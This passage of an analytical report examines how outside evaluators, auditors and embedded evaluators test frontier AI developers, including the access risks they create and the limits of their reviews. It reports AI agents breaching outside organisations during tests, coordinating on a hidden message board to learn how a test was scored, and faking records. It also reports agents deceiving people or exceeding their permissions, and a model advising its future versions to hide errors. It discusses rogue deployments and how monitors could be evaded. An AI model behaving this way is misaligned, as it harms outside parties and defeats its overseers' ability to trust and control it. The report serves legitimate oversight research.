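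Evaluators need to test early versions of a model as well as the final one. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test just before release could not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. But an evaluator with eight days in total is unlikely to test both an early and a final version well.

### What access puts at risk

Developers have good reason to worry about deeper access, mainly because someone might steal the model. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it anywhere and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't get the copy back. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues blame the leak on human and technical errors and inadequate protections.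 Meta had let the weights leave its own systems, whereas evaluators can test a model through an API without receiving its weights.

Even API access carries some risk. Someone can send a model large numbers of prompts and use the answers to train a competing model, which is called distillation. Token probabilities can also reveal details of a model's design, so the access that makes AL2 tests more precise gives competitors more information.

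Evaluators can leak sensitive information by accident. Their notes may contain working jailbreaks or dangerous biological details, and someone might store them carelessly. An evaluator that works for several developers could also reveal one company's methods to another.

A helpful-only model creates a different danger because it will assist anyone who can access it. A dishonest evaluator, or a criminal who stole the evaluator's password, could use it to plan a cyberattack. Attackers already use suppliers to reach larger targets. In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens from Salesloft, whose chatbot worked with the business software Salesforce, and used them to take large amounts of data belonging to Salesforce customers. A small evaluator with access to several developers' unprotected models would be an attractive target.

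It is hard to say how often evaluators cause such losses. Most of the cases in the RUSI report did not involve evaluators, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats they list are hypothetical. LLaMA is the closest case they give to a leak through an evaluation. Developers may keep incidents secret, so the shortage of public cases is only weak evidence that the risk is small.

### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

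Hurel and colleagues developed the matrix in workshops with developers, evaluators and security specialists. Each row is a kind of access, such as sending queries or changing the model's internals, and each column is a risk, such as theft or accidental exposure. They rate a risk as high if that kind of access is a main route to the harm and the harm would be much harder to cause without it. They rate it as medium if the access meaningfully helps an attacker but isn't the main route, and low if it contributes only indirectly.

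Suppose an evaluator asks to read Larch's internals to look for unspoken evaluation awareness. In the matrix, the risk of model theft from reading internals is high, because someone who can read the weights may be able to copy them. The risk from sending queries is medium, because the attacker would have to train an imitation from Larch's answers. These ratings don't estimate how likely a theft is, because they don't account for how trustworthy the evaluator is or how secure the access is.

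The report proposes protections against each risk. To prevent theft, Larch's developer could stop the evaluator from exporting files and keep the weights in a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer that protects data even while it is in use. The developer and evaluator could limit access to the agreed test, log and review each session, and screen staff. Their contract could protect the developer's intellectual property and require the evaluator to destroy its data afterwards. For other risks, the report recommends measures such as hardware security keys, passwords that expire automatically and a duty to report breaches.

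The matrix is a good checklist, but its categories are too broad to settle a request for access. Its row for reading internals covers both weights and activations, although an evaluator may need only the activations. A developer that looked only at the row's rating might refuse the whole request. Larch's developer could instead run the evaluator's analysis on its own servers and return the results without letting anyone copy the weights. It should still limit how much data leaves the servers, because Charnock and colleagues warn that activations can help someone reconstruct parts of a model.

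Charnock and colleagues suggest that the benefits of wider access may outweigh its drawbacks, because companies already volunteer for tests that no law requires. That is weak evidence, since most of those tests involved much less access than AL3. Tools for examining a model without seeing its secrets are also still too slow or cumbersome for routine large-scale use. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is better evidence that wider access is practical. Six METR employees now have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

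### When a test harms outsiders

The RUSI report focuses on people who abuse or mishandle their access and mostly leaves out misbehaviour by the model itself. In 2026, models being tested damaged the systems of organisations that were not involved in the testing.

OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. OpenAI's models had also reached the public internet during outside tests, including one by UK AISI. ITPro reports that the Hugging Face breach prompted a series of admissions by developers, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges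 that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. It isn't clear how many of the 80 happened during tests.

Tests of hacking ability are particularly dangerous if something goes wrong, because they can harm outsiders who never agreed to the test. To find out what Larch can do, an evaluator removes its refusals, gives it software tools and tells it to break into a network. If someone has left the test environment connected to the internet, Larch may attack a real company's server as though it were part of the exercise. When an evaluator leaks a model's weights, by contrast, much of the loss falls on the developer that agreed to the test.

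Anthropic responded by temporarily halting external evaluations of its models' hacking ability. Its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also described a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk training environments. Halting the tests removed the immediate danger but also interrupted outside scrutiny of the ability that had just caused harm.

Evaluators could prevent most accidents of this kind by cutting the test network off from the internet completely, but the test would then be less realistic and the model might recognise it more easily. Where a test needs an outside connection, the developer and evaluator should agree beforehand which systems the model may contact, who will watch it and who can stop it. RUSI's proposed contracts already include a duty to report incidents. That duty should include telling the owners of any outside system the model reaches,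 who may otherwise not know to look for damage.

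## How is a company audited, as opposed to a model?

The test accidents of 2026 depended on network settings, monitoring and staff decisions, which an evaluator can't examine by sending prompts to a model. A company audit covers these as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues proposed a detailed scheme for such audits in January 2026. Outsiders have since completed several reviews that come close to parts of it, but each was more limited than the scheme's higher levels would allow.

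### What a model test leaves out

A correct finding about one model can support a wrong conclusion about the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. Suppose an evaluator correctly finds that the public version of Larch, the invented model, refuses to help with break-ins. The developer may also have a research version with wider permissions, a preview for business partners and a version retrained for one customer. A week after the test, someone may connect the public version to a new tool or loosen a filter. Larch may also refuse a request in conversation but complete the same work when a customer's software links many small steps.

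Security creates a similar problem, because a test of a well-protected public app can miss a poorly protected server that stores the weights. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have already had AI research stolen.

Model tests also can't show how managers respond to the results. An evaluator might report that Larch can break into a hospital's network, but only the company's records and staff can show whether anyone delayed the release, or whether similar warnings had come up before. Model tests can't reveal a large training run the company never mentioned either, though records of how it used its computing hardware might.

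### The proposed audit

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors must be independent and have deep, secure access to non-public information. The proposal focuses on developers that keep their model weights private.

The company audit that Brundage and colleagues describe covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security failures, and harms from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence. It leaves out broad social changes, such as people gradually losing skills they no longer practise. Brundage and colleagues compared their categories with 300 recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The only incidents that didn't fit involved no frontier AI or caused little harm.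 This is reasonable support for the categories, but past incidents can't show whether they cover kinds of disaster that haven't happened yet.

Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence to place in its conclusion. The access levels AL1 to AL3 are separate and describe only what an evaluator may use.

| Level | Time and evidence | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor may miss |
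|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. API access to versions of one system, some internal documents, interviews with key staff, the company's written statements | There are no glaring faults in that system or the related documents | Differences between documents and practice, other systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least. Grey-box access, safety documents, decision records, samples of logs, interviews across departments | Practice matched policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
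| AAL-3, high | Several years. White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The conclusion is very likely to be true of the whole company | Collusion, compromised monitoring tools or hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The conclusion holds even if the company tries hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

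Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026, but considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. Their cost estimates, which they call highly uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. They acknowledge that AAL-1 wouldn't count as an audit by the standards of some other fields.

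### One claim at two levels

Suppose Larch's developer claims that nobody, inside or outside the company, uses a new version of Larch until it has passed a set of hacking tests and a safety committee has approved it.

An AAL-1 auditor spends three weeks running her own hacking tests on the launch version, reading the approval policy and interviewing the head of the committee. She can report that she found no evidence that this version can reliably break into a defended network, and that the company has a written approval policy. Her only evidence that staff followed the policy is the company's word, given in a signed statement.

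An AAL-2 auditor has several months. He repeats a sample of the developer's hacking tests to check that it reported the results accurately. He compares the committee's records with the dates on which each version began running, and he asks engineers as well as managers what happened. He also compares statistical patterns in the outputs of the tested model and the one customers use, to confirm that they are the same model. Suppose he discovers that engineers started using one version nine days before the committee met. The AAL-1 auditor could easily have missed this, because the written policy was sound and the head of the committee may not have known.

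If the AAL-2 auditor had found no breach, he could have concluded that staff followed the procedure for the versions he sampled. But he couldn't have ruled out a secret version that the developer left out of the records it gave him. Ruling that out would require an independent account of how the company uses its computers, which is part of AAL-3.

### Keeping an audit secure and up to date

Auditors need records that model testers rarely see, including incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and logs of computer use. Brundage and colleagues borrow some protections from company mergers, in which a small "clean team" may read a rival's secrets but takes no part in decisions where knowing them would create a conflict. An AI developer could similarly make auditors work on its premises or on laptops that it monitors. If it refused access without a good reason, the auditors would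 assume the worst about what they couldn't see, as financial auditors may do.

Different parts of the company would need checking at different intervals. Auditors might examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and review training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happen. Software would monitor daily changes in the product. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and filter settings, and would become invalid if they changed significantly.

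It is hard to decide what counts as a significant change. Financial auditors have thresholds for how large an error must be to matter, but AI auditors have no agreed equivalent. If every small update to Larch suspended its certificate, the certificate would almost never be valid. If only a new model suspended it, customers could be relying on an audit of a product that had since changed in many small ways.

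Other industries offer precedents for parts of the scheme. Aviation and nuclear engineers treat safety as a property of the whole system and study near misses as warnings. Companies that hire people to attack their networks have learned that creative attackers find weaknesses that checklists miss. Financial auditing distinguishes honest error from fraud, as do the assurance levels, only the top two of which are meant to address deliberate deception. However, Enron and the German payments company Wirecard both collapsed despite having auditors.

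Many industries accepted strict outside checks only after a disaster. American drug makers could sell medicines without approval until a 1937 preparation of sulfanilamide had killed more than 100 people. Brundage and colleagues hope that AI developers will accept audits without such a disaster.

### Reviews of a developer's reasoning

For the methodology review of its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI gave the assessors records of its test runs and details of its retraining method, and collected their recommendations in a structured form. OpenAI's account of the review doesn't give the number of recommendations the company adopted, so readers have little basis for judging how much the assessors influenced the result.

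METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are much more detailed. Anthropic writes these reports to argue that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, and METR assesses the argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the chance that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later disaster. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft so that METR could judge the full argument. Anthropic did the same for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear.

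METR was more critical of Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy for the model, so the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. An employee who thought the chance was 1 per cent and one who thought it was 45 per cent would have given the same answer, so even a unanimous result couldn't have shown that the risk was very low.

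Five employees initially gave other answers. Anthropic contacted them individually and then reported that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In fact, fifteen people thought the chance was below 50 per cent and one had not said. METR also worried that following up only with the employees who had given worrying answers could push the results towards lower risk, though it had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

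METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for different reasons. Its own tests suggested that the model wasn't capable enough, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR (2026) states that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the risk report alone. The review therefore showed that Anthropic's conclusion was probably right but that its published evidence didn't justify it, which a model test would have missed.

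The review also had limits. METR received only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations, and it lacked the expertise to check whether progress in automating AI research is a good early warning for fields such as biology. METR began the review on 6 March and published it on 8 May. Customers had been using Opus 4.6 since February, so the review couldn't have influenced its release. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, but it didn't use the veto or redact anything.

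### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is closer to a company audit because it covers how developers use AI internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. They also supplied non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly AI was improving.

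METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It also considered whether the agents might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evidence included six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks and incidents the companies reported privately. On hard tasks, agents often deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

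METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become harder to stop in the following months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. It argues that regular assessments like this are more useful for detecting misaligned behaviour than a single check when each model goes on sale. That argument is strong, since a rogue deployment could begin before any release.

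Each company decided what non-public information about itself METR could publish, but none had the right to approve the report as a whole. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after they commented. Any company could have left the pilot without the public knowing. METR flagged only the redactions it thought were highly relevant to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A customer choosing between Google and OpenAI would therefore learn little about which one monitors its agents better.

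The conclusion can also be criticised for giving no probabilities. One reader may take "plausibly" to mean a 5 per cent chance and another 50 per cent. METR had criticised Anthropic's survey because its lowest option covered everything from 0 to 50 per cent, yet METR's own wording is even less precise. A number would have been hard to justify, because nobody has a record of past rogue deployments from which to calculate one. But even a wide range would help readers judge whether the risk had risen when METR repeated the exercise.

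The report has some features of an AAL-2 audit, such as its attention to how companies use and monitor AI. But METR relied heavily on what the companies told it. For example, its case that the models' reasoning was informative depended partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained that reasoning to look legible.

### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's largest review of a single incident concerned the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers and examined about 1,300 transcripts, the records of what each agent did and thought. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200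 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test in which some tasks were impossible, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

The repeat visits greatly improved the evidence. At first, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. That search could have missed agents that used the board but did nothing obviously suspicious. After the investigators pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, found by a simple search for use of the board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered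 the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, with many running to millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours to read a transcript of 3 million tokens, assuming about three words to every four tokens. The investigators used AI agents instead, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The team checked what it could by hand but acknowledged that it had probably missed other errors.

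A more troubling weakness is that the agents doing the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The analysing agents often accepted the attackers' own view of their behaviour, and in one case failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no sign that Sol had lied to them but weren't confident that they would have noticed. The attackers had also faked some of the actions recorded in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The examples the team found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful fakes would have been harder to detect. Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt as later admitting that researchers lack good ways to understand what AI agents are doing when many work together. Repeating part of the analysis with a different developer's model would at least have shown whether the two models agreed.

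OpenAI also limited what the investigators could study. The agreed questions covered the agents' behaviour and reasoning between 26 June and 13 July. They excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes would be enough. OpenAI has said that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. The Hugging Face investigation provides a lot of detail about what the agents did, but much less about how OpenAI allowed it to happen, which would be central to a company audit.

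OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it limited the public report to 30 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR said it had noted in the report every removal that was important to its conclusions. It also admitted that some of its drafting decisions reflected a wish not to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future.

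### Auditing before the criteria are settled

An audit needs stated criteria, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no set that is both detailed and widely accepted. The case against auditing now is that, without such criteria, auditors can't say whether a company has done enough. If Larch's developer promises only to "consider safety carefully" before each release, it can pass an audit against its own policy by holding a short meeting, while a stricter company that promises ten specific tests and completes nine would fail. Existing laws help only a little, because they generally require a developer to have a safety policy but don't specify much of what it must contain.

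Auditors would also have to choose their own standards, so different auditors might reach different verdicts on the same evidence, and companies could look for the most lenient one. METR, for example, chose which of Anthropic's claims to assess and designed its own scale for rating them. Another reviewer might have called the weak survey a critical fault rather than a significant one.

The case for starting audits now is that many important claims are factual. Without an industry standard, METR discovered that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer, and an auditor could likewise find out whether engineers used Larch before the committee approved it. Early audits can also show which criteria work. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, which requires audits to compare. They also warn that companies may learn to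 satisfy detailed rules without becoming safer.

Auditors can therefore already check whether a developer's claims are true, but it is premature to judge the developer's practices against a standard when the only one available is its own vague promise. Until better standards exist, an auditor can still report that a promise is too vague to test, which would give the developer a reason to make it more specific.

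## What happens when evaluators work inside the company?

The investigators of the Hugging Face breach spent six days at OpenAI's offices and at first saw only transcripts that OpenAI had selected. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for weeks or months, uses some of its internal systems and talks to its staff. This access makes the evaluator more likely to find evidence that nobody at the company thought to hand over, but it also gives the developer more reason to control what the evaluator may see and publish. Most disputes about embedding concern those controls.

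### From pledges to contracts

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on developers to slow the improvement of their models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that embedded evaluators were the first step in his plan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that his company would follow Anthropic, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, and critics have since judged the company's agreements against that promise.

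The negotiations were difficult. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A trade secret can also be evidence of risk. For instance, a developer may not want rivals to know how much computing power it uses for a training run, but an evaluator may need that figure to judge how much more capable the next model will be.

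Developers also worried that evaluators' staff might take what they learned to a competitor. Attackers could steal information from an evaluator too. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Employees can say things in a private interview that would be awkward to say in front of a manager. Timely publication matters because a warning about a model is of little use once the company has replaced that model. Readers who know the limits on access can discount findings where the evaluator saw too little. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

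### The terms compared

The table compares that agreement with two arrangements at OpenAI. The first was a pilot, begun before the pledges, in which METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the pilot's terms. OpenAI announced the second arrangement, with Apollo Research, on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), quotes Apollo's account of it.

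| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI (pilot) | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | One from each organisation | Six | Six |
| **Duration** | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Announced 15 October 2026, with no end date reported | Four months, with no start date in the announcement |
| **Systems** | Internal code and documentation, on OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises | Tools and systems roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's risk assessors, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Relevant code, data, training results, reasoning traces and checkpoints, for agreed claims, models and periods |
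| **Contact with staff** | Some technical staff, with an escort on site | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved. Apollo may suggest others. |
| **Publication** | A broad summary. Only OpenAI received the full 61-page report. | METR's own findings, without prior approval | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions |
| **Redactions** | Sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. | Narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may object publicly. | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain the effect. |

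In the pilot, METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes. They published their summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. Because they couldn't independently disclose redactions, readers can't tell whether the summary leaves out a minor technical detail or the worst flaw. Both groups expected more transparency in future work, and the two later agreements do provide more.

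### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is sorting its outside evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can still require redactions, which they may challenge in public. Those in the highest tier have similar publication rights and also get access close to an employee's. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier so far, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

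SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. For now, a favourable review from SecureBio is weaker evidence than one from METR, because Anthropic could refuse to let SecureBio publish an unfavourable one.

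Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture in September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to work on model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended. In October, however, Anthropic described all its partnerships except METR's as being at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights, so Accenture may not see everything METR sees. Anthropic was also in talks with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face.

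The six METR staff work apart from the rest of their organisation. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the group's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but prevents the six from asking most of their colleagues to check a difficult judgement.

Anthropic keeps the design of its models from METR because evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. This exception could matter for safety if, for example, the developer of Larch, the invented model, redesigned it to do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Monitors that read the chain of thought would then catch less, and an evaluator who was unaware of the change might not know to ask for the details.

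Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks, though it admits the parallel isn't perfect. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says large banks have whole teams of examiners who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and wants the number of evaluators to grow as models become more capable. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the agreement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

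Krell is right about the volume of material. An agent transcript of 3 million tokens takes about 150 hours to read, so six people working 40 hours a week would finish fewer than two a week. They can read samples instead, but samples often miss rare problems. If one record in a thousand revealed a serious fault, a random sample of 500 would have only about a 39 per cent chance of including it. Six people can still check particular claims thoroughly, but they can't give assurance about the whole company and should say which parts they never examined.

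### How far AI speeds up Anthropic's research

METR has also used internal data to study how much Anthropic's models are speeding up the company's research. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its report on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says the study is separate from the embedded evaluators' work and started well before it. It is still a good example of what outsiders can learn from such data.

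The question matters because AI that helps build better AI could improve models' capabilities faster than people can test them. In the extreme case, known as recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems would develop their successors without human help.

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of the evidence it gathered from Anthropic. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of efficiency and computing power in training, and figures on staffing, code output and spending on AI agents. It also saw internal surveys and conducted about 15 interviews. METR received most of what it requested, but Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive and kept certain topics out of the interviews.

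METR's main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval doesn't cover every source of error. The index relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's looser overall judgement was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

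The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its speed. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain it. It attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly used AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that models would soon do more of the work on their own.

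Employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company.

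Inside access improved the estimate. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher, at 1.9, because it included newer, unreleased models, three of which had finished training between July and October. The difference is small compared with the confidence interval, but an evaluator limited to public models could not have included the latest evidence.

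### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under the terms of the study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its conclusions about risk and state whether they depended on redacted evidence. The conclusions did depend on such evidence. The public version also omits the detailed description of the data METR had seen.

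The redactions do the most damage to METR's forecast. METR saw no evidence that a lack of computing power, data or new ideas would seriously slow progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion because its understanding had changed several times as more details arrived. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of these possible bottlenecks, so readers can't examine the evidence behind those changes.

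METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that the report did not achieve transparency about the evidence. This is a serious limitation because METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret the hidden data, and another group might have interpreted it differently.

McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right choice, though the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

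The argument about a roadmap is strong because a description of how to speed up AI research would be useful to every competitor. But both of McCandlish's reasons for hiding text apply to the same passages, so outsiders can't tell which redactions protect the public and which protect Anthropic's business. The company was also preparing to go public. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report. It would be simpler for a second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality, to read the full report and publish its opinion on whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

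METR's embedding agreement allows redaction on narrower grounds than the acceleration study did, but it may not solve this problem. The known grounds include customer data, privileged material and some details of model architecture. Clubic reports that Anthropic also regards details about training and computing power as trade secrets, and the study depended on those details. How much METR can publish about them will depend on how the contract defines the grounds for redaction.

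### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for what it calls a first phase of embedded assessments. It said they support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge from September 2026. The assessments focus on models during training and internal use, before customers see them.

Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which OpenAI calls subversion. It will assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim supports the two before it, because the absence of recorded attempts would prove little if a model could plan subversion without leaving any sign.

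During the training of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. To find out whether training rewarded the model for this, Apollo needs the training records and the rewards the model received, and OpenAI has agreed to provide relevant ones.

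METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. METR will use checkpoints, records of the model's attempts and monitoring data to look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run, so it can pursue an unexpected problem instead of checking a fixed list of claims. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another test of the monitoring system.

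Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment evaluations that OpenAI runs after training, ITPro reports. Goodfire will study the internals of models during training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

### Access short of the pledge

Critics objected that these terms fall well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also pointed out that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Staff messages there could show what engineers thought of a problem before anyone wrote an official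 account of it.

Her objection about staff contact is more serious. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. That helps an evaluator who already knows whom to question, but it doesn't let an employee report a concern without managers knowing, as METR's proposed private interviews would.

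Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer at Larch's developer tells an evaluator, under the same terms, that someone switched off a monitor for a week during training. If the evaluator finds a log that proves this, it can publish the fact, subject to redaction. If there is no log and the developer declines to confirm the story, the evaluator can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but can't report what the engineer said.

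It is reasonable to require an evaluator to get the developer's confirmation before reporting a casual remark, because the remark may be mistaken. But this rule also lets the developer keep a true account out of a report when the only evidence is someone's memory. An evaluator could reduce this problem by publishing how many confirmations it requested and how many the developer refused.

OpenAI's Lama Ahmad defended the programme, saying it gives evaluators deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use. A spokesperson added that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. The lack of standards explains why the details vary between companies, but not why OpenAI offered less than Altman had pledged. Anthropic had given METR broader access a month earlier, also without a standard to follow.

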